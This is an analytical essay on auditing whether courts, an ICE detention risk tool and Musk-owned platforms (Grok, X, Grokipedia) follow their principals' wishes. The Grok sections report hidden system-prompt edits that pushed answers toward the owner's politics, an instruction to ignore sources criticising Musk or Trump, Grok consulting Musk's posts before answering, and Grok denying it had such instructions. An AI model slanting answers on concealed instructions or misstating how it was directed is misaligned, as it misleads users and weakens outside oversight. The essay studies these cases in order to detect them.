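Few observers dispute that governments in Hungary and Poland took formal control of much of how their constitutional courts were staffed and run. In Hungary the Fidesz party won two thirds of parliamentary seats in 2010. It gave itself the power to choose constitutional judges without the opposition, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and barred it from reviewing most budget and tax laws. In Poland the Law and Justice party (PiS) won power in October 2015 and filled three seats for which the previous parliament had already lawfully elected judges. Laws passed in 2016 required a two-thirds majority to strike down a law and made the court hear cases in the order they arrived, so challenges to new laws had to wait. The European Union opened proceedings against both countries.

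*Stronger Than They Seem*, an Oxford master's thesis (Sheets, 2021), reports that most earlier research had found little or no link between judges' formal protections and how they rule. Some scholars explain this by informal habits that override written rules. Others think competition between parties matters more, because politicians who expect to lose power want independent courts to protect them afterwards. Sheets adds a simpler explanation. Two of the main studies of post-communist courts covered only the courts' first five to ten years and gave each country one fixed score for its formal protections. Because the scores were fixed, the studies could not measure what happens when a country's rules change.

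Her own study follows the two courts through the changes and tentatively finds an effect in both. For Hungary, she used 4,947 rulings on national laws and decrees between 1990 and 2020, assuming that a government wants its own laws upheld and its opponents' laws struck down. After the new constitution took effect in January 2012, the court was 15 percentage points less likely to rule against the government, controlling for case type and political conditions.

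That way of coding cases could produce a fall by itself. If an independent court always upholds 80% of the laws it reviews, and half of them come from the government's opponents, it rules against the government in 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50% of cases. After some years in power, the government has passed most of the laws under challenge. If its own laws make up 90% of them, the figure falls to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, though the court has not changed how it rules. Sheets repeated the analysis with only the laws that the sitting government had passed, and the fall was slightly larger, at 17.5 points, so ageing laws are not the main explanation.

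Selection probably explains much of the fall. Between 2010 and 2016, judges chosen by Fidesz alone were less likely to vote against the government than judges chosen under the old rules who heard the same cases. Sheets found no such gap between left and right nominees before 2010. Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, studied 37 divided full-court rulings from 2010 to 2014. Most of the judges elected after the rules changed backed the government, on average 81% of the time, while judges nominated by left-wing parties opposed it about 85% of the time. He concludes that the judges simply agreed with the parties that nominated them.

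His votes alone cannot establish this, because Fidesz governed throughout those years and the judges never faced a second principal. But two other facts support his reading. The new judges had non-renewable twelve-year terms, so the government had little hold over them. István Stumpf, one of the first judges elected under the new rules, supported the government in only 45% of the cases, apparently without losing his seat for it.

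The most dramatic figures come from *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (2015). In it, the Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee examined 23 rulings chosen for their political significance. Judges elected by the governing side alone became the majority in April 2013. None of the 10 rulings before then served the government's probable interests, compared with 10 of the 13 afterwards. If the date made no difference, shuffling the 23 results at random would place all 10 of the rulings that served those interests after the change about once in 4,000 tries.

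The selection of cases and a change in the law are bigger worries than chance. These organisations openly criticised the government and chose the cases themselves, and nothing in their summary indicates that they did so without knowing the outcomes. A constitutional amendment also took effect only days before the court's majority changed. It annulled the court's earlier case law and added several provisions to the constitution that the court had struck down. Some of the later rulings may have followed from the new text, although several of the older judges read the same text and dissented.

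The individual votes in that study show that most of the new judges had already been siding with the government, in dissent, before April 2013. When they became the majority, their opinions became the court's rulings. An auditor who compared each judge's votes before and after that date would have found them consistent, and could have reported no sign of deference in the same months that the government gained a friendly court.

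The Polish results are harder to interpret. Sheets had only 1,014 usable rulings, and she estimates that the court became 11 points less likely to rule against the government after December 2015, a result that is not statistically significant. In separate models, she replaced the date with scores for how well the rules protected judges and found a significant link with rulings. But the scores fell at about the same time as the government changed, so these models test the same event again. When she used the data to estimate the date of greatest change, the result was 27 October 2015, two days after the election and almost two months before the first of the new government's restrictive laws. Judges may have anticipated the restrictions. With fewer than 60 rulings in a typical year, though, the estimated date could easily be wrong by months.

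After 2017, the few remaining judges nominated by the previous government voted against PiS less often than the new judges did in the same cases. Sheets suggests that they may have been responding to threats, since the justice minister could now start disciplinary proceedings against judges. But several of their colleagues had resigned in protest, so those who stayed were perhaps the least combative. The court's president also appears to have chosen who heard which case, despite a rule that cases be assigned in alphabetical order. If she kept contentious cases away from the older judges, we could infer little from their votes about how they would have decided those cases.

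### How to report that nothing moved

The Polish result does not show that the December 2015 changes had no effect. Readers are less likely to misread it that way if they see the 95% interval for the shift (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) and the smallest shift that the study had an 80% chance of detecting (2.8 standard errors).

| Court | Estimated shift | 95% interval | Smallest shift it could reliably detect |
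|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, from January 2012 | −15 points | −22 to −8 | About 10 points |
| Poland, from December 2015 | −11 points | −37 to +15 | About 37 points |

The Polish estimate is nearly as large as the Hungarian one, but its interval includes both a collapse in rulings against the government and a clear increase. The small number of cases only partly explains this uncertainty. Sheets also adjusted for press freedom, fair elections and the strength of the opposition. These probably changed at about the same time as the government did, so the regression has little information to separate the effect of the new laws from everything else.

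To claim independence, and not merely a failure to find deference, an auditor needs to name in advance the largest shift that would be too small to matter. The claim holds only if the whole interval lies within that margin. In the example of 5,000 cases, the interval of −2.4 to +1.4 points fits within a margin of 3 points, so the court would pass even though it deferred in half of the important cases. Those cases need their own margin. If the court had ruled against both governments in exactly 80% of them, the interval would still extend about 16 points on either side of zero. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 123 important cases under each government, and the court has only 50.

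## Could outputs reveal a policy change inside a government risk tool?

Unlike a court, an agency that relies on software can change thousands of decisions overnight by editing the program. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people facing deportation, did this on 5 June 2017. Its records show that releases fell suddenly on that date, but outsiders needed records requests and lawsuits to find out why.

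### What the tool recommends and who decides

The Risk Classification Assessment is a program that recommends whether ICE should hold someone while the immigration courts decide their case. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, say its use began in 2012 and call it the largest risk assessment tool in the United States. The Obama administration hoped it would limit detention to people who might abscond or endanger others.

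An ICE officer enters information about the person, and the program assesses how likely the person is to flee and how dangerous they are to the public. It also checks whether the law makes detention mandatory and whether the person has a special vulnerability, such as a disability. Fixed rules combine the results into a recommendation. At first, the program could recommend release on a promise to appear, release on bond, or detention without bond, or it could make no recommendation and leave the choice to a supervisor. Officers can object to a recommendation if they write down why, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

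Any one version of the software always produces the same recommendation from the same entries. If officers start objecting more often while the version stays the same, either the officers or the cases must have changed.

### Edits that followed the officers

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the software. They argue that the administration kept editing it to reduce dissent, their word for objections by officers and supervisors. Officers dissented in about 30% of cases around the 2012 election and about 4% in the early months of version 6.3, which ICE introduced in 2015.

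Evans and Koulish, who obtained the scoring rules, report that ICE changed the scores for certain crimes and the thresholds between risk levels. Suppose a person scores 4 points for danger, and "low risk" means 5 points or fewer. If ICE lowers the limit to 3, she becomes a moderate risk even though nothing about her has changed. ICE also reduced the number of risk categories for which the tool recommended release or bond, and passed more of those decisions to supervisors. Later it replaced many of the flight-risk factors with factors based on its enforcement priorities (the kinds of people it most wanted to deport), but supervisors still saw the result as a "risk" level.

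ICE was rewriting the tool to agree with officers, and some officers were probably also learning to trust it. An auditor who saw only the dissent rate might have attributed the change to the officers' trust alone, because a rising rate of agreement between two decision-makers doesn't show which one changed.

The tool lost its bond option in 2015. That date comes from the complaint in a later lawsuit, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York summarised in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020). The move towards detention began before Donald Trump took office, and much of the pressure for it seems to have come from lower in the agency.

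Officers' own politics may have mattered too. As the 2016 election approached, their dissent roughly tripled, from about 4% to almost 14%, although the software and the president stayed the same. The rise came in cases the tool rated a low security risk. Over 44 days around the time the ICE officers' union endorsed Trump, officers dissented from 26% of low-risk ratings. They dissented from 43.5% on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1% on the Wednesday.

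Koulish and Calvo attribute part of the rise to changes in the cases and part to harsher attitudes among officers. The split is uncertain because each office's caseload rose as the election approached. The correlation between caseload and days remaining was −0.85, so the effects of workload and the election are hard to separate. Workload is a less likely explanation for the jump after the endorsement, but that evidence covers only two days.

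### The edit of 5 June 2017

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release and made it refer cases to supervisors two thirds less often. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

Hausman measured the effect with a regression discontinuity in time, which compares the trends in decisions before and after the date. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

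Invented figures for 1,000 people show how such an edit can halve releases even if officers and supervisors treat each kind of recommendation as before. The figures are consistent with the two-thirds cut in referrals and Hausman's overall rates.

| Tool's recommendation | Share released | People before | Released before | People after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 40% | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
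| Supervisor decides | 28% | 240 | 67 | 80 | 22 |
| Detain | 3% | 730 | 22 | 920 | 28 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 101 | 1,000 | 50 |

The edit moves 190 people into the "detain" row. Under the old version, ICE would have released 57 of them (12 with a release recommendation and 45 after referral to a supervisor). Officers who judged each person independently of the tool would still have released those 57. That would bring releases to 79 of the 920 people with a "detain" recommendation, or 8.6%, nearly three times the old rate.

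Hausman found that officers became only slightly more likely to release someone against a detention recommendation. When they did, supervisors became more likely to overrule them, which cancelled some of the difference.

The instruction therefore passed through two layers. The software carried it out exactly and never recommended release again. The officers and supervisors then followed the software closely, though they were free not to. Separating the two layers requires records of both the recommendations and the final decisions. The final decisions alone can't show whether a fall from 10% to 5% came from a change in the tool or from officers becoming stricter while the tool stayed the same.

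Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of changes that ICE made to the flight-risk scores at the same time. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, lawyers suing ICE alleged that the tool's new version also rated long-standing residents as high risks. If so, some officers may have been responding to a higher risk score rather than to the missing option.

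### Did officers follow the tool or agree with it?

Before the edit, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected its detention recommendations.

Hausman suggests that this may reflect officers' lack of independence, since supervisors can overrule them. It could also reflect agreement, since officers had objected to low-risk ratings for years and may have preferred detention, and the old version had produced some releases they would not have chosen. Effort matters too, because officers have to write an explanation only when they reject a recommendation.

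If ICE restored the release option, the results would help separate these explanations. Officers who follow whatever the tool recommends would release many more people, while officers who prefer detention would go back to rejecting most release recommendations. Officers' record before June 2017 makes the second outcome more likely, at least for recommendations of outright release.

In one study that Hausman cites, judges setting bail in criminal cases rejected 12% of release recommendations and over half of detention recommendations, nearly the reverse of the pattern at ICE. He knows of no setting other than ICE in which decision-makers almost never rejected a detention recommendation.

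The bail study by Sloan and colleagues is consistent with this. New risk scores in Travis County, Texas, stopped affecting judges' release decisions after about two months, and the judges had no supervisor to overrule them if they stopped looking at the scores. But Travis County gave judges extra information, while ICE changed its tool's recommendations. Independent decision-makers also don't always ignore software. Hausman cites work by Albright, which found that changed recommendations had large effects on criminal bail decisions too.

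An auditor who compared whole years would probably miss an effect like the one in Travis County, because an increase of about 4 points for two months raises the average for the year by only 0.7 points.

### What the decisions could show without documents

A fall from 10% to 5% is easy to detect. By the sample-size formula used earlier for asylum grants, an auditor needs about 430 decisions on each side of the edit. Version 6.3 handled about 158,000 cases in 18 months, or nearly 290 a day, so two days on each side would be enough if the decisions were independent. But officers in one office share supervisors and local habits, so their decisions are not independent, and a few weeks would be safer. The auditor would also have to test the right date. Trump took office in January, more than four months before the edit, so a test for a jump at his inauguration would have missed the fall.

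The recommendations would have exposed the edit even faster. If a tool normally recommends release in 3% of cases, the chance of 300 consecutive cases without a release recommendation is about 1 in 9,000. But according to Evans and Koulish, ICE kept the tool's results secret even from the detained people, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed their detention.

A complete list would still not have explained why the releases stopped, because a new law or a programming mistake could have had the same effect. Evans and Koulish found one such mistake in the part of the tool that identifies mandatory detention. The tool included people facing removal on charges related to domestic violence, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention law. An auditor who saw only the outputs might have taken that error for a deliberate policy.

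Evans, Koulish and their colleagues spent more than six years getting documents about the tool. When they asked for its risk rules in 2014, after earlier requests, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, replied that it had no such records. The researchers appealed and sued, then signed a settlement the day before Trump's inauguration because they feared that a change of government would reopen the negotiations. They obtained the scoring values, the successive changes to the rules, the training materials and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. They also asked for evidence that the chosen factors predicted risk, but received none.

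With records like these, researchers could trace changes in detention to edits ICE had made, but they couldn't tell from release rates or scoring rules whether someone above the agency had asked for a particular edit.

### The New York lawsuit

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), a legal advocacy group, also had to sue for data. According to the NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, the data showed that, starting in 2017, ICE's New York field office almost stopped releasing people. In February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued over what they called an unannounced "No-Release Policy".

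A later court order gives rates for three periods, which Newsday reported:

| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | About 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The software edit cannot easily explain a fall this large. Releases halved nationally, and the same change in New York would have cut the combined rate from about 29% to about 14%, but it dropped to about 2%. The comparison is rough, since Hausman measured a jump on one date and the New York figures are averages over years. Still, the larger drop in New York fits the plaintiffs' claim that the office there had added its own policy to the new software.

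A change in who was arrested probably doesn't explain the drop in releases. The plaintiffs alleged that ICE was arresting more people with no criminal history, which should have raised the release rate. The release rate also fell from about 47% to 3% among people the government rated low-risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Velesaca v. Decker*. The plaintiffs added that immigration judges released about 40% of the people whose bond requests they fully heard. That suggests many of the detentions were unnecessary, although people with strong cases may be more likely to pursue a hearing.

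ICE replied that the policy did not exist and that its officers used their discretion in every case. It acknowledged that a no-release policy would conflict with immigration law, at least without formal rule-making. In March 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office to return to individual assessments. He concluded that the plaintiffs could probably prove the policy existed, partly because detention rates had risen from 2017 onward. In Accardi's case the Supreme Court had accepted officials' denials that anyone had influenced them, but Hellerstein gave the statistics more weight than ICE's denial.

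His finding was preliminary, and the two sides settled in March 2022. Hausman submitted declarations for the plaintiffs, so the statistical evidence in court is not independent of the academic research.

Under the settlement, ICE agreed to consider release case by case and to accept about three years of monitoring, but releases did not recover. In March 2025 the plaintiffs returned to court with figures showing one release and no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. One release at that rate implies roughly 500 decisions.

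Joe Biden was president for nearly all of the settlement period, so a comparison between presidents would show almost no shift in New York after Trump's first term. That result is equally consistent with an office that acted independently of the White House, a practice that outlasted the administration it began under, or a Biden administration that did not press the office to release more people. The low release rate could also reflect the cases, if ICE arrested mainly people with serious criminal records in those years. The figures count against the idea that officers were only waiting for permission to release people, because the settlement had required them to consider release.

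In mid-2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and that the New York office had not measurably changed its practices. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the order required ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by one day for every day ICE failed to comply. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

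## Do chatbots and feeds follow their owners' views?

ICE kept its tool's results secret, but anyone can question a public chatbot or record what a social media feed shows. Many of these audits concern one owner, Elon Musk. He bought the social network Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. His company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on X. Musk often says publicly what he wants from both products, so auditors seldom have to guess the principal's view.

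### The New York Times audit of Grok

In September 2025, The New York Times published *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, an audit that used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so the reporters could ask the same questions under prompts from different dates. They did this through Grok's API, which gives software developers direct access to the model, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that they examined thousands of answers.

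| Date in 2025 | Grok's instructions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | An earlier prompt | No view on whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Give "politically incorrect" answers | The left linked to "more violent incidents" |
| Early July, after antisemitic posts | xAI withdraws that instruction | A marked swing to the left |
| 11 July | Be more independent and don't "blindly trust" mainstream media | More than half of the 41 answers further right |

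On 15 July xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the first July change to Monday the 7th instead of Sunday the 6th. The difference hardly affects the audit, because a replay depends on the prompt's text rather than its date.

By 11 July, the answers that had moved right were mostly about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved left. The Decoder describes these answers as still leaning left, but the newspaper, as quoted by FlowingData, wrote that they had moved left.

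The second figure matters because "more than half" is, on its own, weak evidence of a general shift to the right. Suppose 21 answers moved right, 14 moved left and 6 stayed put. If each move were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten. The clustering by topic, however, suggests that the moves were not random.

The leftward moves also show that the prompt did not simply transfer Musk's opinions to the model. The reported instructions tell the model to distrust the media or to be politically incorrect. They don't mention taxes or abortion, and their effect on each topic depends on what the model learned in training. In the one-weight model, w would therefore differ by topic and might even be negative for some. An auditor who had asked only about the economy would have reported a much clearer result.

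xAI also sells a version to businesses that runs without these instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Comparing May with July shows only what the edits did, because the May prompt already contained guidance from xAI. The business version shows what the instructions do altogether. If both versions use the same underlying model, the instructions account for the gap between them.

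The comparison can't reveal an influence that xAI trained into both versions. Replaying old prompts also can't reveal changes to the model itself, and MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* raises the possibility that xAI made other changes privately in July.

The audit is good evidence that Grok follows its prompt. Whether the prompt follows Musk is a separate question.

### Musk's complaints and xAI's explanations

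In June 2025 a user complained about a Grok answer saying that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". The Decoder notes that several studies support that claim. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, and the July prompt produced the answer about left-wing violence. The first answer is about deaths and the second is about incidents, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

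Another user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. WBUR reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and that the new answer was low fertility rates, a subject he often raises. Coincidence is unlikely, because the promise came before the change and the new answer matched his known view. Still, Grok's answers vary from run to run, so one changed reply is much weaker evidence than a repeated test.

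Musk has also tried to influence Grok's training. In June 2025 he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train it on. The replies PolitiFact collected included the false claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of deaths.

xAI has blamed staff for two of the most embarrassing changes. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that "Elon was not involved at any point", Fortune (2025) reported. In May, Grok began to raise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI again attributed this to an unauthorised edit, although Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that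 Musk often shares such claims himself. After Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in July, the company apologised.

Even if Babuschkin is right, his account doesn't rule out Musk's influence. The employee may have acted to protect Musk's reputation without asking, like the butler in Ramseyer and Rasmusen's argument, who doesn't wait for instructions. But the employee may equally have shared Musk's views or been clumsily trying to fix something else. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the July changes, and MS NOW reported that xAI did not answer NBC News's questions about them.

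The most direct evidence came from Grok 4 in July 2025. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) credits the AI researcher Simon Willison with discovering that Grok checked Musk's posts before it answered some controversial questions. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily describes Grok searching Musk's posts before giving a one-word answer on Israel and Palestine. For New York's mayoral election, Grok consulted polls and then Musk's posts, and wrote in its reasoning that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, Grok did not cite Musk.

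Auditors usually have to infer that the principal's view entered a decision, but Grok's searches for its owner's opinions made this visible. The searches did not show how much weight those opinions had, and measuring that would require deliberately replacing the opinions Grok found with different ones. The searches could have come from a hidden instruction, from training, or from the model linking its own name to its owner. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on statistically detecting ideological steering, reproduces the published Grok 4 prompt, which calls for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions.

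According to AFP, Grok denied having instructions to consult Musk. But when a reporter asked about a shift towards climate scepticism, Grok's reply attributed it to steps that xAI had taken "under Elon Musk's direction", as quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. Neither reply is reliable evidence about how xAI built the system.

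### A later version and an encyclopedia

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Each user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about abortion, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scale for the answers runs from 0 (most opposed to legal abortion) to 10 (most in favour).

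When Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with strongly liberal users, depending on the turn, and 0.8 with strongly conservative ones. It no longer agreed with liberals but still agreed with strong conservatives. Its answers to moderate conservatives averaged 3.6, less restrictive than Grok 3's 1.9, though Grok 3 had rarely taken a position with conservatives.

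With refusals scored as a neutral 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a simple bias score would have missed most of the change. Timoneda says that the shift matches Musk's public statements but that outsiders cannot tell whether xAI intended it. Nobody can repeat the first half of the test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

xAI was open about the general direction it wanted for Grok. In early 2026 a company spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). A company can declare such an aim without revealing the training or instructions meant to achieve it.

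Researchers can use Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, to test whether the slant grows where the owner has more at stake. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a text classifier to compare how conservative the author of each biography seemed in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version scored further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, but for only 53% of 590 Democrats.

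This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but it mostly follows each politician's own ideology. For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Koch and Posztos estimate:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

Ideology runs from negative (liberal) to positive (conservative). Grokipedia moves a Republican at +0.4 right by about 0.16, hardly moves a Democrat at −0.3, and moves a Democrat at −0.6 left by about 0.07. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia widens the ideological gap between politicians instead of favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as a supporter would. There may still be a modest general tilt to the right, since a politician at zero also moves right, by 0.067.

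They then looked at Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000. If xAI's staff or model had been helping Musk's candidates, the effect should have appeared in these races. The 27 Republicans' biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the committee's money. The difference of 0.016 has a 95% interval from −0.039 to +0.072, which rules out a large extra bias but not a small one.

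A single article that matches an owner's views is weak evidence that an encyclopedia follows them. Triedman and Mantzarlis observe in *What did Elon change?* (2025) that Grokipedia's article on the British prime minister Keir Starmer repeats an accusation Musk has made against him. But many other people have criticised Starmer, and an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles will agree with almost anyone on some claims.

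### The sale of Twitter

Musk owned xAI throughout the Grok audits, but Twitter changed owners on 27 October 2022. Barrie (2022), in *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, followed 961 accounts close to far-right networks from May to November. He gave each account its own intercept, as researchers do with judges, and adjusted for how often it posted. After the sale, retweets of these accounts rose by 70% and likes by 14%.

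Traffic may have risen for everyone, so Barrie also tracked 933 other accounts. Their retweets rose by 28% and their likes by 4%. Relative to this comparison group, the far-right group's retweets rose by about a third (1.70/1.28 ≈ 1.33).

However, users decide what to retweet, not the platform. Barrie thinks Musk's promises of looser moderation attracted sympathetic users, but he acknowledges that he cannot separate this effect from that of a change in the algorithm. He also selected both groups by something they did after the sale, since all of them had paid for a verification badge in November 2022. People who rushed to buy the new owner's product may have been unusually likely to benefit from his arrival.

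A right-leaning feed after the sale would not by itself be evidence of Musk's influence, because Twitter had one before. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment in which Twitter's team and academics moved about two million randomly chosen users to a chronological feed and found that the ordinary algorithm had favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. Another audit just before the sale, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), found that the algorithm mattered much less than whom users followed. Repeating these studies after the sale would be a better test of his influence than counting retweets.

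Musk claimed in November 2022 that hate speech impressions had fallen below their level before the sale. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) instead measured how much hate speech users posted. A rise in posts would not refute his claim, because impressions can still fall if the feed shows those posts to fewer people.

TikTok's US business came under new control in 2026, which gives researchers another change of principal to study. Before then, Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* noted that nobody had demonstrated partisan influence on TikTok, despite public fears. A before-and-after study needs recordings of feeds from before the change, because outsiders can't rerun an old feed.

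### Musk's own reach on X

In February 2023 Musk announced changes to Twitter's algorithm, and many users began to see more of his posts. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, found that views of his posts were far above normal from 13 to 16 February. The running average of views reached four standard deviations above its level in the first week of the month. Views of Joe Biden's posts showed no such rise.

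The share of viewers who liked Musk's posts stayed about the same, so Gravino and colleagues conclude that his posts had not simply become more engaging. That is reasonable but not certain, since an engaging post can spread to people who care less about the author and like it less often, which brings the rate back down. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) recount reports that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts after Biden's post about the Super Bowl did better than his. Musk called press accounts of the episode false. The dated announcements and the jump in his views alone make this the strongest evidence that the platform served its owner, though it served his visibility and not necessarily his politics.

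Graham and Andrejevic suspected another boost in July 2024. They applied a change-point method to data from January to October and found a break around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Trump for president.

| Measure | Musk's account | Other prominent accounts | Musk's growth beyond theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

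The last column divides one growth factor by the other, for example 2.38 ÷ 1.57 = 1.52 for views. The excess growth is large but much smaller than the headline figures.

A gunman had also tried to kill Trump on 13 July, and Musk's endorsement was big news. Either could have drawn more readers to Musk without any change to the algorithm. Pixel Envy criticises the paper, which had not been peer-reviewed, for not mentioning the assassination attempt. X did not reply to a request for comment.

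The evidence for a boost to Republicans in general is weaker. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Graham and Andrejevic compared five accounts from each side, and that the Republican ones gained about 952,000 more views after the break. But the Republican accounts already had more views, and a difference in differences using raw view counts favours larger accounts. If every account grows by 50%, one with 4 million views gains 2 million and one with 1 million gains 0.5 million, a gap of 1.5 million without any favouritism. Retweets showed no significant partisan difference. Pixel Envy adds that the Democrats were politicians, while the Republicans were commentators and Trump's son.

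Evidence from Germany's 2025 election has a similar problem. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz, 2025) reports that engagement with Alice Weidel, leader of the far-right AfD, spiked after Musk endorsed the party on 20 December 2024. An endorsement to an audience as large as Musk's could have caused the spike by itself. The day before the endorsement, he had also announced a major overhaul of the recommendation system, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). X's default feed over-represented parties at both ends of the political spectrum, although Musk backed only one end.

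### Comparisons between developers

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7, made by xAI (by then called SpaceXAI), picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%, as Syzov reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026).

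OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the API and required the model to give a single name, and said that ChatGPT refuses such requests. SpaceXAI did not reply in time. Parikh later used simple prompts to get largely the same recommendations from the consumer apps.

Grok's choices may depend heavily on its web searches. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, and that some of its requests contained extra instructions that the researchers could not see. Because of such hidden instructions, an API version may not be a baseline free of instructions.

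A chatbot's measured political leaning depends on the questions asked. *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, reports the results of a Washington Post test from June 2026. In that test, 40% of Grok's answers leaned left and 33% leaned right, compared with 80% and 3% of ChatGPT's. Grok was the furthest right of the four chatbots tested, which fits its owner's politics. But even if owners had no influence, Grok would have a one in four chance of being furthest right.

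Differences between models are weaker evidence than changes within one, because developers differ not only in their owners' views but also in their training text, the laws they work under, and their rules about when a model should answer. Timoneda's main experiment covered systems from six developers in 7,500 conversations. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT refused to take a position in 7% of its answers, while the other five systems refused in 76% to 100%. Google's Gemma refused in all 900 of its answers, so it gave no stance to compare with anyone's views.

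The language of a question can greatly change how often a chatbot refuses to answer, even when its owner is the same. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English. He also cites research that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant of a political questionnaire. Developers with such different owners are unlikely to have each chosen that position independently, so shared training text or methods probably matter more than the owners' views.

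Models made in China raise the same difficulty. A model may avoid a subject that is sensitive for the Chinese government because the law requires it to, because the Chinese text it was trained on seldom discusses the subject, or because the developer wants to please officials. Only the last is clearly undeclared deference. DeepSeek, the only Chinese system Timoneda tested, gave answers on abortion that ranged from 0.1 to 8.2 depending on the user, so its answers on that topic reflected the user more than any fixed position.

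### How to separate following from resemblance

When outputs resemble an owner's views, that is evidence that the system follows the owner if the outputs change after the owner's wishes change and comparable outputs don't. For models from different countries, researchers could ask one developer's model the same questions in the same language before and after a new law or owner. For X, they could compare the recommended feed with the chronological feed on the same days. An assassination attempt should increase interest in both feeds, but a change to the ranking should mainly affect the recommended one.

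The known episodes involving Grok are weak evidence because people remember the complaints that worked. A fairer test would start from every public complaint Musk made about an answer, including those that had no effect. Researchers would pair each disputed question with a similar one he had not mentioned, and ask both before and after the complaint. Suppose 24 of 40 disputed answers moved towards his view within a week, compared with 10 of the 40 others. Neither a new model nor a general shift to the right would easily explain that difference of 35 percentage points.

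## Can a statistical test detect a change in hidden instructions?

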